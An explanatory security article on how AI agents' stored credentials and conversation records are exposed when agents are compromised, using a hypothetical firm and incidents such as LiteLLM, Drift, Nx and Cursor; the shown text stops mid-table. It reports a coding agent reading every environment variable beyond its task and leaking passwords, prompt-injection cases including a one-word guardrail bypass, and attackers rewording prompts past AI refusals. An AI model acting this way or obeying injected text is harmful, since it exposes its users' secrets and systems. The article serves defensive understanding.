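# Stored credentials and conversation history as targets when AI agents are compromised

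## What does an AI agent store, and how can it be compromised?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions in other systems, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or issuing a refund. For each system it needs a credential, such as a password or key, that proves it has a right of access. It also keeps a record of what people have told it. An agent is compromised when an outsider gains control of it or gets into the computer it runs on, its data stores or the company that provides it. A single compromise can expose both the credentials and the record. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, a post for the security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026.

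### One request, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on behalf of a user. For example, the twelve staff of an imaginary firm share one assistant, which runs on a computer in the office. The firm has connected it to six accounts (mailbox, calendar, code host, file storage, customer database and payments) and has kept every conversation from the past year. One morning the sales manager asks it to find the email in which a customer, Mrs Okoro, disputes an invoice, and to move Thursday's call with her to Friday.

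The message goes first to an ordinary program on the office computer, which connects the staff, the model and the tools. The program checks the manager's login and writes the message to the conversation history. Then it assembles a package of text for the model: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the recent conversation, any saved notes that look relevant, and the new message. The model runs on a provider's servers, so the program sends the package there, along with a key that identifies the firm's account. The provider has a copy of the text and may keep it for a while.

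The model first returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (mail search) and what to search for. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so the program runs the search, attaching the firm's mailbox credential to its request. The mail service returns the matching emails, and the program logs the call and its results and sends the emails to the model in the next package. The loop repeats for the calendar, with a different credential. It ends when the model writes its answer to the manager, which the program displays and adds to the history. The program may also save a note for later sessions, for example that Mrs Okoro prefers Fridays.

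One short request used four credentials, including the manager's own login, and left text in at least four places. Bigger systems use more credentials and leave text in more places. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which one model plans and others carry out the steps, each calling tools or querying stored memory.

### The credentials

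A password is a secret that a person or program sends to sign in. An API key serves the same purpose for software. The service issues a long random string and accepts it with each request. Both usually work until somebody changes them. An access token is a short-lived credential for calling a service, and a refresh token is a longer-lived one that a program exchanges for new access tokens so the user doesn't have to sign in again. A program uses a private key to compute a signature, which the service checks against a matching public key. The private key is never sent over the network, but it is stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can sign too.

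API keys and most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. Unless the service detects unusual behaviour, it cannot distinguish a thief's requests from those of the firm's program. Multi-factor authentication may not help, because the service asks for the second factor at sign-in and issues the token afterwards. Rubín gives this warning about stolen session tokens in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, a study for the security company Gen Digital, and adds that the damage depends on a token's permissions, its lifetime and the service's own controls. A stolen access token works until it expires, and a stolen refresh token can sometimes be used to obtain new access tokens.

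On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM, a company whose open-source software passes requests to language models, accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The file contained the master key to the platform on which LiteLLM ran its own agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, which would have stopped it working, but according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), nobody then revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the platform and took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the account of the organisation's owner, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave access to every repository LiteLLM had. Under the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access that the present task needs,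 the token would have been able to propose changes and do little else. LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), reports that three GitHub tokens had been stolen by the end.

The imaginary firm's assistant holds these six credentials:

| Account | Kind of credential | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Refresh token | Reading and sending mail from the firm's shared address |
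| Calendar | Refresh token | The appointments of all twelve staff |
| Code host | Private key | The firm's source code, to read and to change |
| File storage | Refresh token | Contracts, invoices and personnel files |
| Customer database | Password | Names, addresses and orders of every customer |
| Payments | API key | Refunds and payouts |

The access tokens that the program obtains with the three refresh tokens are replaced too often to list. The count also excludes the key used to pay for the model, because it doesn't give access to any of the six accounts.

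All six credentials sit in one configuration file on the office computer, which is poor practice and very common. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, has an entry on this habit. MITRE D3FEND's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* explains that secret managers and encrypted vaults exist, but people often put API keys, tokens and connection strings (database addresses, frequently including the password) in less protected places because that is convenient. An attacker who reads the file gets valid credentials for systems outside the agent and no longer needs the agent. The same files tend to list the agent's tools, standing instructions and settings, as MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Configuration* notes, so the thief also learns what each key is for. The alternative is a credential broker, a separate service that holds the credentials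 and authenticates approved requests on the agent's behalf, but the firm does not have one.

### The records

Conversation history is the stored record of what users and the agent said to each other. A trace also includes the tool calls, the files the agent read and the results. Agent memory consists of notes that an agent keeps between sessions and rereads later. After the manager's request, the history contains two or three sentences, the trace contains the full text of Mrs Okoro's emails, which nobody at the firm typed, and the memory contains a remark about Fridays.

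The difference mattered in November 2026, when Notion, which makes workplace software, told customers that attackers might have obtained chats with its AI assistant. The chats were at Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for it. Notion put the share of affected workspaces below one percent and explained that the transcripts carried no label of author or workspace and no tool-call results. It was history without the trace, then, and customers' documents stayed out of it unless someone had pasted them into the chat. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, was not much reassured: the missing labels are little use to somebody who typed a client's name or a password. (How secrets get into chats is a subject of its own.)

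These records can be stored in four places, often several at once. Coding agents that run on a user's machine commonly keep prompts and whole conversations in local files. Web-based assistants keep them with the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. The model provider receives every package of text and may retain it. Any of these companies may pass data on to a subcontractor, as Notion did. The firm's office computer holds the history, the memory and the traces. The model provider has copies of whatever it retained, and a monitoring service that the firm pays to watch for errors also receives the traces.

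### Using, copying and reading

What an attacker can do with stored credentials and conversation history depends on how they get in. Sometimes they can only get the agent to use a credential for them, such as by having it send email, without ever seeing the mailbox token. Shutting down the agent stops this. Copying a credential is worse because the attacker can keep using it from another computer after the agent is shut down, so the firm has to revoke it and replace it with a new one (rotation). If an attacker reads the conversation history, the firm has nothing to revoke. It can only limit the exposure beforehand by keeping less history and restricting who can read it.

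In security, an attacker's reach, or blast radius, is everything the attacker can read or change from a given position, directly or step by step. Five ways of compromising an AI agent give attackers rather different reach.

Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent without breaking into any system. The attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. An email in Mrs Okoro's thread, for example, might ask the assistant to send the firm's invoices to an outside address. The model receives the manager's request and the email as one stream of text and cannot reliably give the request priority. Developers can't simply stop agents from taking instructions from what they read, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, agents learn to use their tools from such text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026)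 cites a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Until Microsoft patched it, a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The attacker can use the credentials through the agent's tools, and can read any text that reaches the model if some tool can send it out. Copying the credentials is harder in a design like the firm's, where the program attaches them and the model never sees them. But an agent that can open files may be able to open its own configuration, and MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes attackers who use an agent's access to mail, documents and code to collect passwords that people left there.

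Malware on the host gives the attacker copies of the credentials and the history together. It is usually an infostealer, which copies credentials and files from a computer in bulk. Rubín found that several infostealers now collect the folders of agents such as Claude, Cursor and Cline, and that adding another agent can take one update to a list of file paths. Over three months, Gen Digital's software detected two of these infostealer families among tens of thousands of its users. A detection does not mean that the theft succeeded, and some agents keep their tokens in storage that the operating system protects. Still, the trade in stolen data is large. Okta, which sells identity-management software, examined a free sample that criminals released on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. It contained 5,871 folders, one for each infected machine, with logins, session tokens and API keys. Malware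 can also take an agent's data without looking for it. The Hacker News (2026) reported a February case in which an infostealer that was probably after ordinary secrets also took the device keys, behavioural instructions and access token of someone's assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. With that token, a thief could pose as the owner's software and use the agent as well as copy from it. At the imaginary firm, one infection of the office computer would take all six credentials and the whole year of conversations.

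A tampered component runs inside the agent's own software and can do whatever that software can do, so it can use, copy and read what the agent stores. The LiteLLM attackers gained this access by publishing a tampered release. Releases had normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attackers had the tokens of two engineers. On 21 October they published a version of LiteLLM that harvested credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads, though the version stayed on the main public index of Python packages for only about two hours. Many of those downloads were presumably automatic, so the number of victims may be much lower. Within about four and a half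 hours of the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Some agents make credentials easy for a malicious component to steal. Researchers at LayerX found that Cursor, a coding tool, kept API keys and session tokens where any installed extension could read them, whatever its permissions. Cursor responded that users are responsible for deciding what to trust, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

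A breach at a provider gives the attacker whatever that provider holds, and customers often do not know what that is. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract to retain no data, Cornelißen writes, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained some. Attackers can also reach a provider through its own suppliers. In the second of Fireworks' two October break-ins, they came in through a cloud company that hosted its development machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks lost customers' secrets in the first break-in, and Notion later reported exposed API keys for third-party services, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*. Read and McCarthy found that the October attackers searched for stored environment variables, the settings through which a hosting platform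 passes keys to the programs it runs. In two cases they traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes. Some suppliers hold less sensitive data. When attackers breached Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, in November 2025, they got names, email addresses and browser details, but no chats, passwords or API keys, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. For the imaginary firm, a breach at the model provider or the monitoring service would expose conversations and the emails in the traces, but not the six credentials kept in the office, unless one of them appeared in the text.

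Misuse by an insider is not strictly a compromise, since no outsider gets in, but it can have the same result. Kim and colleagues come closest to describing it with their "internal adversary", who can access some or all of an agent's components. They rate this position as the most severe and the least practical for an attacker to obtain, but an employee who maintains the system already has it. The person who looks after the firm's office computer can copy six credentials from the configuration file, or read what eleven colleagues asked the assistant over a year, without defeating any protection. Other staff cannot open the file, but if the assistant uses the same six credentials to answer all twelve people, a junior employee with no right to see the personnel files can ask it to summarise them.

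## Why does holding many credentials make an agent a valuable target?

Malware, a tampered component or a dishonest employee could each take all six of the imaginary firm's credentials from one file. Storing them in six files might be safer, depending on how much effort an attack takes and whether the files were really separate.

### The attacker's calculation

An attack is profitable on average when pV > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the total value of what the attacker would steal, and C is the cost of the attempt.

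Suppose, using invented figures, that a credential is worth $2,000 to a thief, and that an attack on a credential store costs $5,000 and has a 50% chance of working. If one store holds ten credentials, the attacker can expect to take 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 from a $5,000 attack. If each credential has its own store, and each store needs a separate $5,000 attack, the attacker can expect to take $1,000 from each and so loses $4,000 per attack on average. With these figures, a store becomes worth attacking once it holds six credentials, which is how many the firm's assistant has.

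Splitting the credentials among ten stores does not by itself reduce the expected loss. Someone may still attack all ten out of spite, with government funding, or because they guessed wrong about the contents. If each attack still has a 50% chance of success, the expected loss is 10 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $10,000, the same as before.

| | One shared store | Ten separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings per attack | $10,000 | $1,000 |
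| Attacker's average result after costs | $5,000 gain | $4,000 loss |
| Owner's expected loss if attackers try every store | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of losing all ten credentials | 50% | about 0.1% |
| Chance of losing at least one | 50% | about 99.9% |

Splitting helps in two ways. It deters a rational thief, and if one attacks anyway, the chance of losing everything is only about one in a thousand (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times). The drawback is that some loss becomes nearly certain in such an attack. A business that could survive losing five accounts but not ten should still prefer to split.

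The table assumes that the owner's loss equals the thief's gain. This can understate the loss, since personnel files may fetch little from criminals and still cost the firm a great deal. The table also assumes that the ten attacks cost the same, succeed or fail independently, and yield one credential each. In practice, any of these three conditions can be false.

### Malware that costs almost nothing per victim

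The $5,000 is the cost of attacking one chosen store. People who run infostealers instead infect whatever computers they can and sort through the stolen data afterwards. If a campaign costs $5,000 and infects 10,000 machines, each machine costs 50 cents. A single $2,000 credential covers that on average if the thief has at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of stealing and using it, so splitting credentials across stores doesn't deter these attackers.

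Some criminals don't pay the $5,000 either. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes developers who supply the malware and servers to affiliates, who pay nothing up front and can keep 70 to 80% of the revenue. Adding another agent to the targets costs almost nothing, and Rubín explains that the updated list of files can also reach computers that are already infected. Gen Digital's software detected infostealers of all kinds among more than 3.3 million users in the first half of 2026, though most of those detections probably had nothing to do with agents.

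Law enforcement can make this kind of theft harder, at least for a while. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the company worked with Europol and others to shut down more than 200 domains and addresses that criminals used to control those two pay-as-you-go malware families. But in September, Rubín was finding another infostealer with AI agents' data on its collection list almost every day.

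The February 2026 theft from an OpenClaw user fits this pattern. The malware searched broadly for certain file types and folder names, and Hudson Rock, the security company that found the case, saw no module built for OpenClaw. The Hacker News reported that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer available since 2018. It took the agent's memory files along with the access token and device keys. Hudson Rock inferred from the agent's instructions to read and organise freely that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar entries. This was a single infection, and the token would let a stranger connect from outside only if the owner had left the agent open to the internet.

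Hudson Rock expected criminals to write modules that decrypt and interpret agents' files. Seven months later, Rubín described updated file lists, which are simpler and seem to be enough. In October, Coker (2026) reported in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that Symantec had warned of an infostealer that can take API keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini.

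Thieves can also make money from such credentials without exploring what else the credentials open. Anthropic has warned that criminals use stolen session cookies to run up usage on other people's Claude accounts, according to Arntz's *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026). Others package working accounts for resale. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes AI session tokens and API keys in the logs that infostealers produce. This sets a minimum for V, because even a thief with no interest in the firm's customers can sell the firm's access to a model.

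Splitting up the credentials still limits the damage here if they are on different machines. Storing them in six files on the office computer wouldn't help, because the same infection would copy them all.

### Stores that fail together

Keeping ten stores on different machines is not enough if they all run the same software, because an attacker who pays once for a way into that software can open all ten. The attacker then again spends $5,000 for an expected $10,000, and the chance of losing all ten stores goes back up to 50%.

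OpenClaw could fail this way. Each owner runs a private copy, but The Hacker News reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted hundreds of thousands of copies that outsiders could reach over the internet. One flaw that let a stranger run code on them would affect many owners at once.

Hosting services concentrate the risk further because they store many customers' keys in one place. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a company called Smithery hosts the small programs, or MCP servers, that make these connections. Researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found a bug in how Smithery built these programs. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the bug exposed a token that an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers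 and obtain the API keys of thousands of customers, each of whom had entrusted Smithery with a few keys.

### Credentials that unlock other credentials

Adding up the value of each credential separately can understate what they are worth together, because one credential can give access to several accounts. For example, someone who controls a mailbox can reset the passwords of other services that send reset emails to it. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, attackers could buy an expired domain, receive the former owner's email and reset the password of that person's account on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI now checks daily whether the domains behind its users' email addresses have expired.

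Suppose that the imaginary firm has taken five of the six credentials away from its assistant and left only the one for the mailbox. The firm registered most of its accounts under that shared address. A thief who copies the mailbox token has this reach:

```
Mailbox
 ├─→ reset email from the customer database
 │     └─→ names, addresses and orders of every customer
 ├─→ reset email from file storage
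 │     └─→ contracts, invoices and personnel files
 │           └─→ a spreadsheet of supplier logins
 │                 └─→ the suppliers' ordering sites
 └─→ reset email from the payment service
       └─→ chain ends: the service also wants a code
           from the owner's phone
```

The suppliers' sites were never connected to the assistant. The payment service stays protected because a reset leads to a fresh sign-in, where a second factor does help. In the ten-credential calculation, a mailbox that can reset the other nine is worth $20,000 to a thief. Attacking that one store is therefore profitable, even if the owner has carefully separated the rest.

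An attack in August 2025 followed such a chain on a large scale. Nx is a tool for building software, distributed through npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. According to Strumpflohner in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, attackers exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated workflows on GitHub, stole the token for publishing to npm, and put out malicious versions for four hours on 26 August. The malware collected tokens and keys from the computers where it was installed and posted them in public GitHub repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names.

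The Nx "s1ngularity" attack began with one publishing token. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets in the posted data, about half of them still valid. Two days later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in those repositories, 11,168 of them valid. That was about 35 times as many secrets as in the first step, and about ten times as many valid ones. The exact scale is uncertain, because GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories while Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reported over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts.

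The malware also looked for AI coding tools on each machine (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets. Such tools are useful to an attacker because they already have permission to read files and don't need a list of paths. But GitGuardian found that they produced the list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried this. Wiz concluded that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken contained fewer than 100 different valid secrets. Ordinary code that read tokens and settings directly caused most of the damage.

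The failures came from a mixture of safeguards and luck. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default settings confined almost a quarter of the Gemini runs to the folder they started in. Some victims' accounts had run out of credit, and many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The attackers reworded the request during the attack, and one version led to more refusals. A more practised attacker using the tools of late 2026 may not have the same trouble.

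### The Drift theft

In the same month, other attackers targeted Salesloft, the company that made and ran Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to get the agent's credentials. Customers connected Drift to their own systems through OAuth, the standard behind most buttons for connecting one service to another. Drift therefore held OAuth access and refresh tokens for every organisation that had connected it.

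Salesloft said the attackers had been in its GitHub account since March 2025. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that they downloaded code from it over several months, then entered Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they got into GitHub or from there to the cloud.

Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts sales and support records. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. In Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys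 and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce prevented further exports by revoking all of Drift's tokens.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that, according to a Google analyst, the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Another Google analyst explained that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Most of those organisations might not have been worth a months-long operation individually, but they had all connected the same agent, which put their tokens together in a store that was worth the effort.

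How far the chain went after that is less certain. In August, Google's investigators had not yet seen anybody use the credentials found in the exported data. One of the victims was Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships and had its own connections to clients' Salesforce accounts. In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity through Gainsight's applications and revoked their tokens too. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that a criminal group, ShinyHunters, claimed to have used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight and from there into another 285 Salesforce accounts. The group had reason to exaggerate, but TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* gives a similar estimate from Google of more than 200.

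The attackers didn't need to trick the Drift agent or use its language model, and they could have done the same to any service that kept so many customers' tokens together. The agent mattered because it gave hundreds of companies a reason to hand over those tokens.

### Agent credentials in public view

These cases don't show how common badly kept agent credentials are. GitGuardian scanned public code on GitHub during 2025 and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when the company tested them. They included keys for search services, connection strings for databases and tokens for office tools such as Notion. An attacker could obtain any of them just by searching public code, so C was close to zero.

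GitGuardian sells the remedy, so its count deserves scrutiny. The scan covered files that people had published, usually by mistake, so it is weak evidence about the far larger number of agents whose settings stay on a private computer, like the firm's. It also produced a count rather than a rate. In an earlier study that came closer to a rate, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 202, or 5.2%, of the repositories it copied from Smithery's registry.

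The count of 2,117 valid secrets may understate or overstate the danger. GitGuardian cannot test every kind of credential, so some of the other 21,891 may also work, though others are surely expired, revoked or dummies that its filters missed. A working key may also open nothing of interest, and GitGuardian's risk models rate about a tenth of valid secrets as low-impact. The count is solid evidence that the habit exists and is dangerous, but the firm cannot use it to estimate how likely its own file is to leak.

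Users put keys in configuration files because setup guides for popular MCP servers show them how to, and some programs won't start without a key. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, a study for Okta, that any user of the same computer could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code (a code editor). They also looked at how outside security products connected to Microsoft's Security Copilot. Three quarters of the connections supported a fixed API key, a fifth supported a username and password, and only 5% supported the OAuth method that issues short-lived tokens.

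Fixed keys are worth more to a thief because they stay valid for a long time. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found working in public code in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Winterford and colleagues write that attackers often search for static tokens first. This is presumably because a buyer can pay for such a key today and use it next year.

### Browsers, password managers and build servers

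Very little of this is specific to agents. A browser stores dozens of logins, and a password manager exists to put all of a person's passwords in one place. Build servers, which assemble and test software automatically, need keys to the code, the cloud and the package index. In October 2025, in a theft much like the Drift one but without an AI agent, criminals copied 28,000 repositories from a system that Red Hat's consultants used. The repositories contained credentials for some of Red Hat's clients' systems, and the theft affected about 800 organisations.

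GitGuardian's data from another malware campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, supports the objection. The malware took 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were build servers rather than personal computers. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than a hundred, so the firm's assistant, with six, is a modest target by comparison.

In the same data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, in settings files, caches and build outputs. Unlike splitting access among several credentials, copying one credential doesn't reduce what a thief gains by finding it. The extra copies make the credential easier to find and give the owner more places to clean up.

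One well-guarded store can therefore be better than many poorly guarded ones. Suppose the ten $2,000 credentials go into a vault that an attacker has a 5% chance of opening. The attacker's expected gain falls to $1,000, below the $5,000 cost of the attack. If someone tries anyway, the owner's expected loss is $1,000 instead of $10,000. GitGuardian recommends central vaults for roughly this reason, and because people who can easily fetch a key from one place are less likely to keep their own copies.

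If attackers try, the chance of losing every credential at once is 5% with the vault, compared with about 0.1% with ten independent stores. The vault's protection also has to improve as its contents grow in value, but owners tend to add credentials more readily than they improve security. To deter a $5,000 attack on ten credentials worth $2,000 each, the chance of success must stay below 25%. With 200 such credentials, it must stay below 1.25%.

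Most agents protect stored credentials far less well than a password manager does. A password manager encrypts what it holds, opens when its owner unlocks it, and normally offers a password only to the site it belongs to. An agent has to work while its owner is busy or asleep, so something must unlock the credentials without a person there. Rubín points out that encrypting the files may then achieve little, because if the agent's software unlocks them for any program running under the user's account, an infostealer can get them too.

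Build servers also work unattended, so they are the closer comparison. But a build server follows a prewritten script. When outside text changes what it does, as happened at Nx, the cause is a bug that a programmer can find and fix. An agent works out what to do from the text it reads, some of which comes from strangers.

In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs showed that an attacker can use an agent's access without ever seeing its credentials. The researchers tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an agent handle incoming requests on a software project. According to GitGuardian (2026), they posted an ordinary-looking request in an organisation's public repository, containing instructions for the agent. The agent, which could also read the organisation's private repositories, fetched a file from one of them and posted the contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails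 against this, but a one-word change to the request got past them. The harm was slight because the file was only a README, a project's introductory page.

This changes the calculation for the imaginary firm more than the number of its credentials does. An attacker must infect the office computer, tamper with the software or bribe somebody to reach the configuration file, but can reach the assistant by sending an email to the shared address and waiting for a search to return it. A browser with the same six logins would only display that email. If the assistant followed the instructions in one such email in a thousand, and all six accounts were worth $2,000 each, every email would be worth $12 to its sender on average. The true figure would be lower, because the assistant's tools don't allow everything the credentials do, but sending an email costs far less than a cent.

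## How do credentials end up in conversation records?

Credentials get into conversation records because an agent's software saves any password in a message along with the rest of the message. It also logs any password that the agent reads while it works. The imaginary firm's conversation records may therefore contain keys from its configuration file, and someone who steals only the records could find those keys in places that nobody set up to protect secrets.

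### One pasted key

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the process into five stages. (The "tokens" in the title are the fragments of text that a model processes, not credentials.)

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: the software around the model copies the secret into the history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
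3. Trigger: something prompts the agent to disclose or misuse the secret, such as prompt injection, a malicious tool's reply or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution: the secret authorises an action, such as reading, deleting or publishing data, running up charges or moving into another system.
5. Persistence: the secret goes on working for whoever holds a copy, outside the agent and the session it came from.

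Propagation is easy to underestimate. Suppose that the imaginary firm sends its parcels with a courier, which is not one of the assistant's six accounts. The bookkeeper wants to know why last month's bill was so high, so he pastes the courier's API key into the chat and asks the assistant to write and run a small script that downloads the list of shipments. By the time he has his answer, the key could be in all of these places:

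| Copy | How the key gets there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The program saves the bookkeeper's message before the model reads it | The firm |
| Model context (the text sent to the model) | The program sends the message to the model, then sends it again with each later step of the conversation | The model provider, for as long as it retains the text |
| Trace | The program logs the tool call that runs the script, including the key | The firm and its monitoring service |
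| Generated code | The model writes the key into the script, and the assistant saves the script to the code host | The code host, and anyone who can read the repository |
| Error report | The script's first attempt fails, and the error message quotes the whole request | The firm and its monitoring service |
| Agent memory | The assistant saves a note on how to reach the courier, with the key in it | The firm |

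Pasting the key once has given it to four organisations. The next time somebody asks about parcels, the program may also add the note from the agent's memory to its input to the model, which would put the key in a new conversation with its own history and trace.

If the bookkeeper realises his mistake and deletes the message, he removes only one copy of the key. Revoking the key at the courier makes every copy useless at once, but he has little reason to think this is necessary once the key no longer appears in the chat window.

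Not every agent would make all six copies. Kenney and colleagues list the places where copies can arise but don't measure how often they do. They rate a secret pasted into a prompt at 25 out of 25 for likelihood and impact combined, the same as prompt injection delivered through outside material. They describe these ratings as expert judgments for setting priorities. They also work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials, so they benefit if the problem is seen as serious. But their basic claim, that agents can leave copies of secrets, follows from how agents work and doesn't depend on the ratings. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also includes secrets retained in a model's memory or in protocol logs in its list of the top MCP risks, which Kenney and colleagues cite.

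Kenney and colleagues' example of a real breach is less helpful here. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications. As they note, this does not show that anyone took or used every secret, and the breach involved a store meant for secrets, not a conversation record. The Cursor breach, a few weeks after their paper, gave much better evidence for propagation.

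The paper argues that good design can remove the introduction and propagation stages altogether. If no reusable secret enters the text given to the model, most of these places never receive a copy. The paper tests a credential broker that works on this principle. Execution is harder to deal with, because an agent that holds no secret can still take destructive actions that it has permission to take.

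### Secrets that nobody typed

A rule against pasting keys into the chat would have stopped the bookkeeper, but agents also pick up secrets while they work. If the sales manager asks the assistant which suppliers deliver on Saturdays, a search of the firm's file storage may well return the spreadsheet of supplier logins. The program then logs the spreadsheet's contents in the trace and sends them to the model provider, although the manager never asked for a password and may never see one.

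Coding agents are especially prone to putting credentials into conversation records because software projects are full of settings files. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports a case that began with a routine code review. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. Udinmwen also reports that an assistant leaked passwords for production systems and personnel-system tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

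The assistant's "confession" is weak evidence by itself, since a model can write a fluent account of events it has no record of. A single report also cannot show how common such leaks are. But the behaviour requires neither malice nor an attacker. A program that lacks a setting normally stops with an error, whereas an agent looks for another way to finish the task. The quickest way is often to read everything, and whatever the agent reads goes into the trace.

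Credentials can also be saved when a user approves a command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. If the user tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command in a file, including any password the command contains. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in such files across 1,994 public GitHub repositories. The users had published the files with their code, presumably without looking inside. Like GitGuardian's count of MCP configuration files, this count covers only published files and is not a rate.

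A credential can enter the records even when neither the user nor the model has seen it. This happened with Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The documentation from its developer, Nous Research, lists one file for OAuth tokens and a separate folder for sessions, but the sessions folder holds request dumps as well as transcripts. A request dump is a copy of a failed request to the model's provider, which Hermes saves for debugging. Every such request carries the credential in its authorization header.

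According to *Security Issue*, an early bug report to the project, one of these dumps contained the header with a partly masked key, the agent's standing instructions, the complete message history, the descriptions of all 31 tools and the details of the error. The masking left the first eight and last four characters of the key visible. This weakness, which the report points out, is small, because if a random key has 40 letters and digits and 28 are hidden, about 10⁵⁰ possibilities remain, far too many to guess.

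The report rated the current risk low to medium because only the computer's owner could open the folder, but it warned that the risk would rise if copies ended up somewhere less private. In October 2026, a public notice on the project's issue tracker described a similar problem. Hermes can export a user's profile, and the export left out the obviously sensitive files, including settings, authentication data, logs and session transcripts. The request dumps were not on the exclusion list, so the export included them, and by then they contained the full, unmasked authorization header. Anyone who shared an exported profile might therefore have shared a working key.

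The project has since changed Hermes to mask the header before writing a dump, but dumps already on disk remain unchanged. The developers also had to redact the request body, because it contained the message history, which would still have exposed a key like the bookkeeper's.

### The Cursor breach

In October 2026, an attacker used credentials from old agent traces to get into the business tools of Cursor, the coding tool company. Cursor described the incident on 13 November in *An update on our recent security incident*. It had permission to train models on coding sessions unless the user had turned on the Privacy Mode setting. It shared some traces from those sessions with Fireworks, which also ran models for Notion. Cursor shared them through a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, and had issued Fireworks an access key for it. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key and an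 attacker obtained it.

| What the attacker had | What it gave access to |
|---|---|
| The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | A bucket of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025 |
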